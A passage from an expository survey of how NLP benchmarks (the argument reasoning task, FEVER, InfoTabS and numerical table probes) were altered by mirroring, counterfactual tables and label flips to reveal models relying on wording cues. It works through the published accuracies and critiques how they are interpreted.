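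According to the updated text of their paper, Niven and Kao trained BERT only on original items and used the mirrored ones for development and testing. The caption of their results table, however, mentions mirrored training data. The choice matters because they also report that training on negated items lifts BERT above chance. They attribute this gain to cues that combine the claim with the warrant. The Google pair contains such a cue. A model can get both versions right, without using any information about search engines, by picking the warrant with "not" when the claim has "not" and the other warrant when it doesn't. Niven and Kao argue that their set-up blocks such rules because the combinations occur with different frequencies in the training and test data.

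Faulty items could also explain the fall. Habernal and colleagues required only that the alternative warrant give some support to the opposite claim, however weak. Their final check, that only one of the two warrants works, covered the original claims but not the negated ones. Niven and Kao don't report a human score on the mirrored items, so their paper doesn't show how many are faulty. But faulty items alone probably would not have lowered BERT's score to 50%. If it had kept its usual 71% on the originals and guessed on the mirrored items, its total would have been about 61%. To score 50% overall, it would have had to choose the wrong warrant in roughly 70% of the mirrored items, as happens when a model picks the same warrant for both versions of an item.

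Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the models they trained, but it's too strong as a claim about BERT in general. Those models had only 1,210 training items, in which cues predicted the answers, and such training favours the cues whatever else a model could have learned. Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were better, and they call it a very strong learner for this reason.

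Habernal and colleagues had earlier tried adding items with opposite claims to their training data, and their models then did no better than chance. They suspected that the opposing claims were too alike for the models to tell apart. In hindsight, the added items had also cancelled the cues in the warrants. Niven and Kao had entered a system in the 2018 competition on this dataset, and in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) they wondered whether it was learning the intended task, since hiding part of the argument reduced its accuracy only slightly. The 2019 result drew more attention, including an article in The Gradient, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

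### Later results on the argument task

Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from the 2018 competition. The winner, GIST, scored 71.4% on the original test set and 50.0% on the mirrored one. The other five scored between 46.6% and 55.5% on the mirrored set, and Niven and Kao's own system scored highest.

Models that were never trained on the task give a different kind of evidence, because they could not have learned this dataset's cues from its training items. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), each model scored how natural the text was with each option, and the option with the higher score counted as its answer. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, got 54.3% on a set named ARCT1 and 59.9% on ARCT2, which appears to be the mirrored set. BERT-large got 47.7% and 51.7%. If ARCT2 is the mirrored set, RoBERTa's answers depended at least somewhat on the claim,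 though possibly through a match in wording.

Recent models do far better on the original items. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave models four worked examples and measured macro-F1, an average over the two answers that is close to accuracy when the answers are balanced. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.908, Qwen3-32B 0.876 and Mistral-22B 0.779. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on the task. It scored 91.7%, or 92.6% if it first learned to break arguments into premises and conclusions. Both scores are close to the 90.9% achieved by people with extensive training in reasoning.

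A model can't learn many cues from four examples, so Niven and Kao's explanation of BERT's score is hard to apply to Llama's. Llama may have memorised answers, because the dataset has been public since 2018. Niven and Kao's explanation could still apply to models trained on the task. Ryu and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.7% without task training, while the base version of the same size scored 86.5% after it. Some of that gain could come from cues in the warrants. Both studies used the original items, and running the same models on the mirrored versions would show how much of their accuracy depends on the claim.

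A score near chance on this task can also result from answers in the wrong format. When Ajjour and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to think step by step, its score on the same items fell from 0.908 to 0.549. Llama sometimes didn't follow the required answer format then, and the researchers assigned a random answer whenever they couldn't extract one.

### Cues in a fact-checking dataset

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019) applied mirroring to FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against sentences from Wikipedia. FEVER's labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info", which correspond to entailed, contradicted and neutral. A BERT model given only the claims labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. It was only about 8 points behind NSMN, a leading system that also used the evidence.

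To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked the phrases $w$ in the claims by their local mutual information with each label $l$:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common with the phrase than without it, which is similar to high productivity. The factor $p(w, l)$ gives more weight to frequent phrases, as coverage does. Negations dominated the list for contradicted claims, as in SNLI. Contradicted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data and 90% in the development data. For "failed to", the figures were 88% and 96%.

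A model can judge some claims from general knowledge, so Schuster and colleagues tried to measure how much this helped. They trained a simpler claim-only model twice, and it reached 57.3% accuracy with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. Knowledge stored in the word representations therefore added about 3 points, and most of the accuracy above 33.3% came from something else. BERT may have gained more from knowledge, because its training data included Wikipedia.

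Even a model with perfect knowledge should use the evidence, because facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until she won in July 2019. A model that associates "failed to" with contradiction would have rejected the claim even when it was true.

### Crossing claims with evidence

For each original pair of claim and evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a new pair with contrary facts but the same relation between claim and evidence. They then paired each original claim with the new evidence and each new claim with the original evidence. One of the original claims is the false statement that the basketball player Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers.

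| Claim | Evidence | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (old) | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons (old) | Contradicted |
| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played for the Giants and no other team (new) | Contradicted |
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers (old) | He played for the Giants and no other team (new) | Entailed |
| Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons (old) | Entailed |

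Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label. A model that answers "contradicted" whenever it sees "did not" is right about the first row and wrong about the third. A model that relies on prior knowledge does no better, because it accepts the claim that Johnson played for the Lakers in both rows where it appears.

Schuster and colleagues built 956 pairs from 239 FEVER items. They left out the neutral label because neutral items are easy to produce. Two people labelled a random 285 of the pairs and agreed with the gold labels 94% of the time, so wrong labels can't account for the accuracy drops of 23 to 28 points. "Reweighted" refers to a training method they designed to weaken the cues.

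| Model | FEVER development items | New set | FEVER items, reweighted | New set, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

Schuster and colleagues are not entirely clear about what their new-set figures cover. Their introduction gives 58.7% as NSMN's accuracy on the symmetric test set, but their results table labels the column as the generated pairs. The difference affects how bad the score is, because they had picked only originals that NSMN classified correctly. If NSMN had judged those by the claim alone, it would get two of the four pairs in each group right: the original and one of the two pairs with the new claim. It would then score 50% on all four pairs but only 33% on the three new ones, so 58.7% is either 9 or 25 percentage points better than ignoring the evidence. On both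 readings, NSMN made some use of the evidence, but far less than its 81.8% on FEVER suggests.

### Reweighting the training data

Writing a mirrored training set by hand would have cost too much, so Schuster and colleagues changed how much each existing training item counts. Suppose that of 100 claims with "did not", 80 are contradicted and 10 have each of the other two labels. If each of those 20 claims counts eight times, all three labels have a total weight of 80, and "did not" no longer favours any of them.

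Because a claim contains many phrases, the weights have to balance all of them at once. Item $i$ gets the weight $1 + \alpha^{(i)}$, where $\alpha^{(i)}$ is positive (and unrelated to the $\alpha_k$ that counts a cue's applicable items). The bias of phrase $j$ towards label $c$ is the weighted share of the items containing the phrase that have that label:

$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\, j \in x^{(i)},\; y^{(i)} = c} \left(1 + \alpha^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{i:\, j \in x^{(i)}} \left(1 + \alpha^{(i)}\right)}$$

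Here $x^{(i)}$ is the claim and $y^{(i)}$ its gold label. A program looks for the weights that minimise the sum of each phrase's largest bias, plus a penalty for large weights. The model then trains as usual, except that errors on heavily weighted items count for more.

As intended, the weights reduced the share of "did not" that belonged to contradicted claims from 83% to 35%. But accuracy on the new set rose by only 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT, and on the ordinary FEVER items it fell by 4.8 and 1.6 points respectively. The drop on FEVER is expected because the cues still work on those items. After reweighting, BERT still did 23 points worse on the new set than on FEVER, although single phrases in the claims had almost stopped predicting the label. Part of the remaining gap may come from combinations of phrases, or from facts BERT had learned from Wikipedia, which the weights don't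 affect. BERT may also have been poor at comparing claims with evidence.

### What mirroring removes and what it leaves

The symmetric set defeats every claim-only rule, including rules that nobody has thought of. Each claim occurs equally often with both labels, so for any property $f$ of the claim alone,

$$p(\text{entailed} \mid f) = p(\text{contradicted} \mid f) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The property can be a word, the sentence's length, or whether the claim is true in the real world. The same equation holds for any property of the evidence alone. In the argument task, mirroring guarantees the same for the reason and two warrants together, because only the claim differs between partners.

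There is no such guarantee for properties of the claim and the evidence together. The correct answer is itself such a property, so a test that removed them all would be impossible to pass. Shortcuts of this type therefore survive. Another of Schuster and colleagues' groups pairs the claims that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor with evidence that calls him English in one version and American in the other. A model can get all four pairs right by answering "entailed" when the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence, or just by counting shared words. Counting shared words fails on the Magic Johnson group, where the evidence about the Giants supports a claim about the Lakers, so how much such shortcuts raise a model's score depends on how many groups resemble Tim Roth's.

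Detecting these shortcuts requires test items in which word overlap suggests the wrong answer, such as a claim that repeats most of the evidence's wording but changes who did what to whom.

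## Counterfactual tables built from Wikipedia infoboxes (InfoTabS)

Schuster and colleagues flipped labels by pairing claims with newly written evidence sentences. A detailed study based on InfoTabS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia infoboxes (the summary boxes beside many articles), flips them by changing the tables instead. The study tests a RoBERTa model from 2019, so its numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but it shows how hard it can be to work out why a model fails on altered tables.

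### The dataset and the model

InfoTabS has 23,738 claims, each paired with one of 2,540 tables. For *INFOTABS*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to read a table and write one true sentence about it, one false sentence and one that might or might not be true. These became the entailed, contradicted and neutral claims. The instructions discouraged easy tricks such as adding "not" or changing a number.

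One of the tables describes an album by the band Supertramp. These are its main rows, lightly reworded.

| Breakfast in America | |
|---|---|
| Length | 46 minutes 6 seconds |
| Genre | Pop, art rock and soft rock |
| Release date | 29 March 1979 |
| Recording dates | May to December 1978 |

The table entails the claim that this is a 46-minute pop album and contradicts the claim that it came out at the end of 1979. The claim that it has 6 tracks is neutral.

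InfoTabS has three test sets, each with 200 tables and 1,800 claims. The α1 set resembles the training data. For α2, experts turned entailed claims into contradicted ones and vice versa, changing about 2.2 words per claim, and left the neutral claims unchanged. This makes α2 a label-flipped test set, but it uses different tables from α1, so the two sets can't be compared pair by pair. The tables in α3 cover subjects missing from the training data, such as diseases and festivals.

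In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta and colleagues examine RoBERTa-large, trained on 16,538 InfoTabS pairs. RoBERTa reads text, so a program first turns each table row into a rough sentence containing the row's name, the table's title and the value.

| | α1 | α2 | α3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 84.04% | 83.88% | 79.33% |
| Full model (claim and table) | 74.88% | 65.55% | 64.94% |
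| Claim-only model | 60.48% | 48.26% | 48.89% |
| Most common label | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

Seeing the table appears to raise the score on α1 by 14 points, from 60.48%. That probably overstates the gain, because a model can score higher without the right table. When Gupta, Mehta and colleagues trained the same kind of model with each claim attached to a random table, it scored 65.11%, which reduces the gain to 10 points. A smaller BERT model gained almost nothing, scoring 63.45% from the claims alone and 63.54% with the tables.

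### How the items were altered

Gupta and colleagues altered claims, swapped parts of tables and rewrote tables by hand. The examples below use the Supertramp album and the 125-minute film *Bridesmaids*.

| Alteration | Table | Claim | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim edited, label kept | Unchanged | The album came out towards the end of 1989 (was 1979) | Contradicted, as before |
| Claim edited, label flipped | Unchanged | The album is 56 minutes long (was 46) | Entailed → contradicted |
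| Row swapped | The album's length is now 125 minutes | The album runs for over 3 hours (was a claim about *Bridesmaids*) | Contradicted, as before |
| Title swapped | The album's table now has the title "Bridesmaids" | *Bridesmaids* is a pop album 46 minutes long | Entailed, as before |
| Table rewritten | The release month is now December | The album came out at the end of 1979 (unchanged) | Contradicted → entailed |

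A program made most of the edits to claims. It found names, places, dates and numbers, and used words such as "over" and "before" to work out which changes would keep the label the same. For example, the claim that *Bridesmaids* runs for over 3 hours is false, and raising the number can't change that. Lowering it to two and a half hours also leaves the claim false, but lowering it to two hours makes it true. Halving or doubling a number usually flipped the label, and people corrected the cases where it didn't.

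The swaps keep the label because the claim moves with the information it depends on. When the film's length moves to the album's table, the claim about that length moves too, with the album's title replacing the film's. The new pair no longer matches the real world, but the claim has the same relation to its table as before.

Flipping the label by changing the table took more work. Three annotators rewrote tables by hand, producing 885 altered items from the training data and 942 from α1. They left out neutral claims, because making one true or false usually means inventing a new row. When they checked one another's labels, they judged 86.57% of the α1 labels correct, so a model that answered every item correctly would still score below 100%.

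### Results on altered tables

The original items in this comparison are also only entailed and contradicted claims, which is why the full model's starting accuracy isn't 74.88%.

| Items | Model | Original | Altered, label kept | Altered, label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full | 94.38% | 78.53% | 48.70% |
| Training | Claim-only | 99.94% | 82.23% | 0.06% |
| α1 | Full | 71.99% | 69.65% | 44.01% |
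| α1 | Claim-only | 60.89% | 58.19% | 27.68% |

The largest drop in the results, from 99.94% to 0.06%, was inevitable because the annotators changed only the infobox, which the claim-only model is not given. The model gives the same answer before and after the flip, so every item it got right before is wrong afterwards. Because it had memorised almost all of the training claims, it got almost none right after the flip.

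On α1, the claim-only model's two accuracies add up to 88.57%. An answer of "entailed" or "contradicted" is right for exactly one version in each pair, so the model must have answered "neutral" on the other 11.43% of pairs, which is wrong for both versions.

The same arithmetic shows that the tables influenced the full model's answers, though not nearly enough. If the model had ignored the tables and still got 71.99% of the originals right, it could have scored at most 28.01% after the flip. It scored 44.01%, 16 points higher. Gupta and colleagues describe that score as close to random, but 28.01% is a fairer baseline than chance.

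A general lean towards one label probably didn't cause the 28-point fall. The annotators flipped both entailed and contradicted claims, and InfoTabS has about as many of each, so a lean towards either label should roughly cancel out. A lean towards "neutral" would lower accuracy on both versions. Shortcuts in the wording, prior knowledge, and faults in the altered items are likelier causes, since they vary from claim to claim.

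Swapping rows and titles also helps test whether a model relies on prior knowledge. A model that relied on its memory of *Bridesmaids* would reject the claim that it is a pop album, even though the altered table entails the claim. But when the label stayed the same, accuracy on α1 fell by only 2.34 points for the full model and 2.70 for the claim-only model. This is weak evidence against a large role for memory, because many contradicted claims, such as the one about an album of over three hours, stay false in the real world after the swap, and a model relying on memory would still label them correctly.

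Accuracy on the training items fell much further after the swaps, by 16 points for the full model and 18 for the claim-only model. Both models were trained on the original claims, and a new title is enough to stop a sentence from matching the memorised version.

RoBERTa models don't always do this badly when the evidence changes. Srikanth and Rudinger tested a smaller one on SNLI, and it scored 91% on the ordinary test set and at least 76% when their edits swapped "entailed" and "contradicted". The InfoTabS model had about 3% as much training data and a harder task. It may have relied on the wording of claims partly because it had never learned to read the tables well.

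### Changing the claim instead of the table

Editing the claims did less damage. These are the α1 results, again without neutral claims.

| Model | Original | Edited claim, label kept | Edited claim, label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 68.94% | 69.56% | 51.48% |
| Claim-only | 63.52% | 60.27% | 31.02% |

The full model lost 17 points when an edited claim flipped the label, compared with 28 when an edited table did. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the structure of a claim and very little on the names and numbers in it. This fits the results, because replacing 46 minutes with 56 doesn't change the structure, so a model that relies on structure will give the same answer whether or not the label has changed.

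Editing the claims is a weaker test than editing the tables, because it can also change the cues in the claims. On the training items, the claim-only model got 19.23% right when the claims were flipped, compared with 0.06% when only the tables changed. The model never saw a table, so the higher score can't have come from checking the facts.

In *TABPERT*, Jain, Rai and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of edit using a program they built for altering tables. They started with 47 tables from α1 and the 423 claims about them. Annotators changed one copy of each table so that its entailed and contradicted claims swapped labels. For other copies, they changed the claims or wrote new ones, adjusting the tables where necessary. They also made neutral claims harder by adding true details from the table. This produced 982 altered items.

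| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Full model | 78.91% | 61.26% |
| Full model, relevant rows only | 74.11% | 65.85% |
| Claim-only model | 64.32% | 44.85% |

Flipping the label by changing the table lowered the model's accuracy more than flipping it by changing the claim, which agrees with the larger study. People did about equally well on each kind of item, so it is unlikely that the altered items were simply harder or badly made.

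When the model saw only the relevant rows, its score fell by about 5 points on the original items but rose by about 5 on the altered ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that it had been using words in irrelevant rows as cues. Such cues would help on data that resembles the training set but mislead the model on altered data.

### Shortcuts or prior knowledge?

A model that follows the wording of a claim and a model that recalls the real facts can both keep the old answer after a flip. Gupta and colleagues try to tell the two apart by checking whether the claim-only model was right about that claim. The table below covers the α1 pairs in which the full model was right on exactly one of the two.

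| Full model on original | Full model on altered table | Claim-only model on original | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 33.12% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 11.79% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6.48% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11.43% |

The full model was right only on the original in about 45% of pairs and only on the altered version in about 18%. Subtracting these shares from its accuracy on each version gives a pair consistency, the share of pairs where it was right on both, of only about 27%. This would have been 32% if its answers to the two versions had been unrelated, so the model tended to give the same answer to both versions.

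In the 11.79% of pairs where the claim-only model got the original wrong, Gupta and colleagues argue that the wording of the claim can't explain why the full model got it right. They attribute the full model's failure on the altered table to prior knowledge. In the 33.12% where the claim-only model got the original right, shortcuts in the wording could have caused the error, although they think prior knowledge contributed there too.

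This separation is weak. The claim-only model is also a RoBERTa, with the same prior knowledge as the full model, and the claims usually name their subject. If RoBERTa had learned the length of *Breakfast in America* before it was trained on InfoTabS, the claim-only model could use that fact too. Errors caused by familiar facts should therefore be more common in the 33.12% than in the 11.79%, which is nearly the opposite of how Gupta and colleagues interpret the two figures.

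The cases in which the full model went from wrong to right are also a problem for the argument. Recalling real facts helps on the original tables and hurts on the altered ones, so more pairs should go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Among the claims that the claim-only model got wrong, 11.79% of pairs went from right to wrong and 11.43% from wrong to right, a difference of about three pairs out of 942.

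Still, the near-tie doesn't rule out prior knowledge. For most of these claims, the claim-only model had given the label that became correct after the flip. A full model that followed the same wording would go from wrong to right, so something must have had about as large an effect in the opposite direction. That could have been prior knowledge, or wrong gold labels on the altered tables, since a model that correctly keeps its answer is then marked wrong.

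The claim-only model can also fail to reveal shortcuts that need a little of the evidence. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a BERT model given only SNLI claims scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the evidence raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed unsolvable by shortcuts. For example, it correctly marked the claim that a young boy is crying as contradicted once it was also given the word "camera". In InfoTabS, a claim combined with the table's title or the name of one row could allow a similar shortcut.

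After the flip, the full model's errors were concentrated on claims the claim-only model got right, which suggests that the full model often followed the claim's wording. The figures don't give a usable estimate of how many errors came from prior knowledge.

### Deleting the relevant rows

If a table no longer has the row for an album's length, the claim that the album lasts 46 minutes becomes neutral. Gupta and colleagues paid workers to mark the rows that each claim depends on, then deleted those rows to test whether the model changed its prediction to neutral.

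On α1, 75.41% of the model's "entailed" answers and 77.02% of its "contradicted" answers did not change to "neutral" when they should have. On α2 and α3, the figures were between 74.70% and 81.10%. In most of these cases, the model gave the same answer as before.

Some of the model's answers also changed after edits to the tables that should have made no difference. On α1, deleting an irrelevant row changed 5% to 6% of the "entailed" and "contradicted" answers, and shuffling the rows changed 9% to 12% of them, although the order carries no information. Deleting the relevant rows changed about 24% to "neutral", so some answers did depend on those rows.

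Gupta and colleagues also compared the rows people had marked as relevant with the rows whose deletion changed the model's answer, using 4,600 entailed and contradicted claims from the development and test sets. The model was right on 70% of the claims, but it was both right and dependent on all the relevant rows for only 21%. For 46% of the claims, no single deletion changed the answer. They take this to mean that the model ignored the table completely, which goes a little too far, because if two rows support the same answer, a model can use both and still give that answer when one is missing. For instance, the album's recording dates are enough to reject a claim that it dates from the 1960s, even without the release date.

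Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object more generally to removing evidence, because a model that has always seen claims with evidence may behave strangely without it. That behaviour could be mistaken for either attention or inattention to the evidence. The objection is weaker when only one row of a table is removed, because the input still looks like a table.

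Their own test replaces each item's evidence with evidence from another item chosen at random and counts how many "entailed" and "contradicted" answers change. RoBERTa-large changed 100% of these answers on RTE, a small entailment dataset, but only 69.8% on MNLI, a much larger dataset with more shortcuts in its claims. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of them on MNLI when the prompt had no worked examples and 62.0% when it had nine, even though the examples improved its ordinary accuracy. A model's use of evidence therefore depends on the dataset and the prompt as well as the model.

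These percentages are much higher than the 24% on InfoTabS, but the random swap is an easier test. Random evidence usually shares few words with the claim, so a model can detect the mismatch from word overlap alone. Removing one row from a table leaves the title and all the other rows in place, so the model has to detect that one particular fact is missing.

### Retraining on altered items

A model may fail on altered items because it can't do the task or because it never had to during training. To tell which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to train the model a little further on altered items. If it then does well on both the altered and the original test sets, the training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If accuracy on the original set falls, the two kinds of data conflict in some way,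 such as having different label proportions.

In separate experiments, Gupta and colleagues retrained their full model on 100 altered claims and on 100 items with altered tables, then tested each version on α1.

| Test items | Before (claims) | After 100 altered claims | Before (tables) | After 100 altered tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | 74.88% | 67.44% | 74.88% | 69.72% |
| Originals without neutral claims | 68.94% | 68.05% | 71.99% | 66.05% |
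| Altered, label kept | 69.56% | 65.67% | 69.65% | 75.03% |
| Altered, label flipped | 51.48% | 57.91% | 44.01% | 50.40% |

In both experiments, accuracy rose by about 6 points on the flipped items and fell on the ordinary test set. Using 300 altered items instead of 100 barely changed accuracy on the flipped claims and raised it by less than 2 points on the flipped tables. Gupta and colleagues take the trade-off as further evidence that the model relies on shortcuts that work on one kind of data but not the other.

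A simpler explanation for the results on the altered claims, none of which were neutral, is that the model had probably just learned to answer "neutral" less often. Ordinary accuracy fell by 7.4 points, but accuracy without neutral claims fell by only 0.9, so most of the loss must be on neutral claims. Each table in the test sets has three claims with each label, according to *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training* (2022). If the 0.9-point loss is typical of all the entailed and contradicted claims, accuracy on neutral claims must have dropped from about 87% to about 66%.

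Liu and colleagues warn that retraining a model on items with imbalanced labels teaches it that imbalance, so the result is weak evidence of its abilities. Cues in the altered items can have a similar effect. In one numerical reasoning test they examined, 35% of the claims contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. One model closed its entire performance gap on that test after training on 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic but enough to learn that those phrases usually go with the neutral label.

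Accuracy on the non-neutral claims fell by 6 points after retraining on altered tables, so neutral claims can't explain most of the loss. The model's accuracies on the original and flipped items added up to 116.0% before retraining and 116.5% afterwards. By the sum rule, this means that the share of pairs in which it got both items right, minus the share in which it got both wrong, barely changed. After retraining, the model kept to the original label less often, but it was no better overall at telling which label fitted which table.

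Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) found larger trade-offs in a follow-up with more altered claims, *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. They retrained a large RoBERTa on 500 claims with one kind of edit at a time. The model's accuracy on α1 was 72.72% before retraining.

| Kind of edit | Accuracy on that kind, before | After | α1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
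| Typing errors | 57.3% | 59.2% | 75.28% |
| Paraphrases | 67.1% | 66.8% | 73.56% |
| Negation | 46.9% | 71.9% | 66.94% |
| Numbers | 67.2% | 85.4% | 62.06% |
| Places | 70.2% | 86.1% | 55.78% |

Retraining on altered places also raised accuracy on altered numbers, from 67.2% to 84.6%. Practice with place names seems unlikely to teach a model to compare numbers. In the examples that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues give, changing a number or a place turns an entailed claim into a contradicted one, while typing errors and paraphrases don't change the label. If most of the altered claims about numbers and places are contradicted, a model could improve on both by answering "contradicted" more often, but that would lower its accuracy on the balanced α1 set.

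Training on altered items doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Elazar and colleagues added claims with randomly swapped evidence, labelled neutral, to the full MNLI training set instead of retraining on altered items alone. A T5 model trained this way changed its answer after a random swap 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned only to check whether the claim and the evidence share a subject, which would not help with a table where a single number has changed.

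## Numerical probes on tables, and models that score higher after the flip

Gupta and colleagues' InfoTabS model lost accuracy when they flipped the labels. Akhtar and colleagues tested models on numbers in tables and found that several gained accuracy after the flip. They took some of these gains as evidence of label bias. A model that is biased towards the new label scores higher after a flip, but other things can also raise its score.

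### How the probes were made

Akhtar and colleagues call an altered item a probe. The original (base) claims come from five table datasets. TabFact is by far the largest, with 118,275 claims about Wikipedia tables, followed by InfoTabS. TAT-QA contains questions about tables in financial reports and TabMWP contains maths word problems, so the researchers rewrote each question and its answer as a claim. The fifth dataset, ToTTo, supplied the counterfactual tables. Each item is labelled either entailed or contradicted.

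A program found claims containing a suitable number and changed them according to rules. Some examples (lightly reworded) use the *Hulk* table or a table about the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who is 1.85 metres tall and turned professional in 2001.

| Type | Base claim | Label-preserving edit | Label-flipping edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | The film takes about two hours | about 2 hours | 1 hour |
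| Scale | Nadal is 1.85 metres tall | 185 centimetres | 5.2 feet |
| Comparison | Nadal turned professional after 2000 | after 1995 | before 1990 |
| Negative numbers | The month's result was −5 million dollars | minus 5 million | 5 million |

For a numeration flip, the program converts digits to words or words to digits and replaces the value with a random number within 50% of the original. For a scale flip, it converts the unit incorrectly (the correct conversion of 1.85 metres is 6.07 feet) or substitutes a unit of the wrong kind, such as kilograms. A model can reject a height in kilograms without using the table.

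Most of these flips probably go from entailed to contradicted, because a random number rarely makes a false claim true. Comparisons are an exception, because replacing "after" with "before" can correct a false claim. Akhtar and colleagues don't report how many flips go in each direction.

The reported total is 286,857 probes, 76,404 of them label-flipping, but the breakdown by type adds up to 288,095. The difference of 1,238 equals the 1,000 counterfactual-table probes plus the 238 word problems, so the reported total probably leaves those out. Numeration accounts for more than half of the probes, and only the 1,000 counterfactual ones change the table instead of the claim.

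Akhtar and colleagues tested ten models, all now several generations old. They trained seven of them further on base claims. Of these seven, TAPAS is a version of BERT that also receives the row and column of each cell, TAPEX learned to imitate a program that runs database queries, and DeBERTa is a general language model already trained on entailment. The other four, NT5, LUNA, PASTA and ReasTAP, have extra training or design features for numbers. The last three, FlanT5, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered from a prompt with zero or two worked examples.

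### Removing a minus sign

The main results are relative changes in accuracy:

$$\text{reported change} = \frac{A_{\text{flip}} - A_{\text{orig}}}{A_{\text{orig}}}$$

This measure exaggerates gains by weak models. A model that starts at 20% can gain up to 400%, while one that starts at 85% can gain at most 18%. The appendix has the accuracies themselves, which are more informative. These are four of the results for negative numbers whose minus sign the program removed.

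| Model | Original | Flipped | Sum | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 97.01% | 2.90% | 99.9% | −97.01% |
| FlanT5, no examples | 20.37% | 55.63% | 76.0% | +173.14% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 85.00% | 86.87% | 171.9% | +2.20% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 88.00% | 32.00% | 120.0% | −63.64% |

By the sum rule, a model that never changes its answer has original and flipped accuracies that add up to 100%, and TAPEX's sum is within 0.1 percentage points of that. Its pair consistency is at most 2.9%. TAPEX may have labeled nearly every claim entailed, or it may have compared the digits and ignored the sign, which would also produce the same answer before and after the flip.

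The arithmetic probes help separate these explanations. In one, the claim that *Hulk* made $108.4 million profit is flipped by changing the figure to $120.9 million, so here the digits change. TAPEX's accuracy still fell from 95.92% to 4.28%. Ignoring minus signs can't explain that, but a strong bias towards "entailed" can. The arithmetic claims come from TAT-QA, and combining a question with its correct answer makes a true claim, so the training items may have been mostly entailed. That can't fully explain the result, though, because DeBERTa got only 58% of the same original claims right.

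FlanT5 has the most impressive percentage, but its accuracies on the original and flipped claims add up to only 76%, the worst total. Guessing between two labels would average 100%. If the original and flipped claims are properly paired, FlanT5 was wrong on both versions in at least 24% of pairs. It may sometimes have given neither label, which counts as wrong on either version. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that prompted models handle "minus 22" better than "−22". But rewriting the sign as a word only raised FlanT5's accuracy from 20.37% to 28.98%, so the sign's format doesn't explain most of the 35-point rise when the sign disappeared.

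Of the four, only GPT-3.5 with no examples did well on both versions. If the items are paired, it answered at least 72% of the pairs correctly in both versions, yet its reported change is just 2.2%.

The original and flipped claims may not be perfectly paired. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the original negative-number claims is 87% in the comparison with label-preserving edits and 85% in the comparison with flips, so either the claims or the model's answers differed between the two comparisons. The flipped score, 86.87%, equals 86 out of 99, while the scores for the originals are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 claims with one answer missing. Such small mismatches would hardly affect the conclusion about TAPEX, but they make exact pair counts for the other models unreliable.

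### Opposite changes, equally poor discrimination

The arithmetic results show that the direction of a change can be misleading. TAPEX's reported change is −95.53%, and that of FlanT5 with no examples is +265.07%. In the appendix, FlanT5's accuracy goes from 22.42% to 81.08%, a total of 103.5%, and TAPEX's accuracies total 100.2%. So neither model could reliably distinguish a correct profit from an incorrect one, and they differed mainly in which answer they gave more often. GPT-3.5 with no examples did much better than both, going from 85.5% to 89.5%, a total of 175%.

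Akhtar and colleagues mark some results as "label flipped" but not those for arithmetic, sorting or word problems, so treating these figures as results on flipped labels is an assumption. The arithmetic probes are probably flips, because the original claims already contain the correct result and the only edit described replaces it with a wrong one. A fall from 96% to 4% would also be very strange if the gold labels had stayed the same.

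Akhtar and colleagues interpret FlanT5's higher accuracy on flipped claims both as robustness on negative numbers and arithmetic and as a possible sign of label bias. The sums support the label bias interpretation for arithmetic.

GPT-3.5 leaned in different directions depending on the prompt. The table gives its accuracy before and after each kind of flip.

| Flipped claims | No examples | Sum | Two examples | Sum |
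|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 54.11% → 73.37% | 127.5% | 90.57% → 56.83% | 147.4% |
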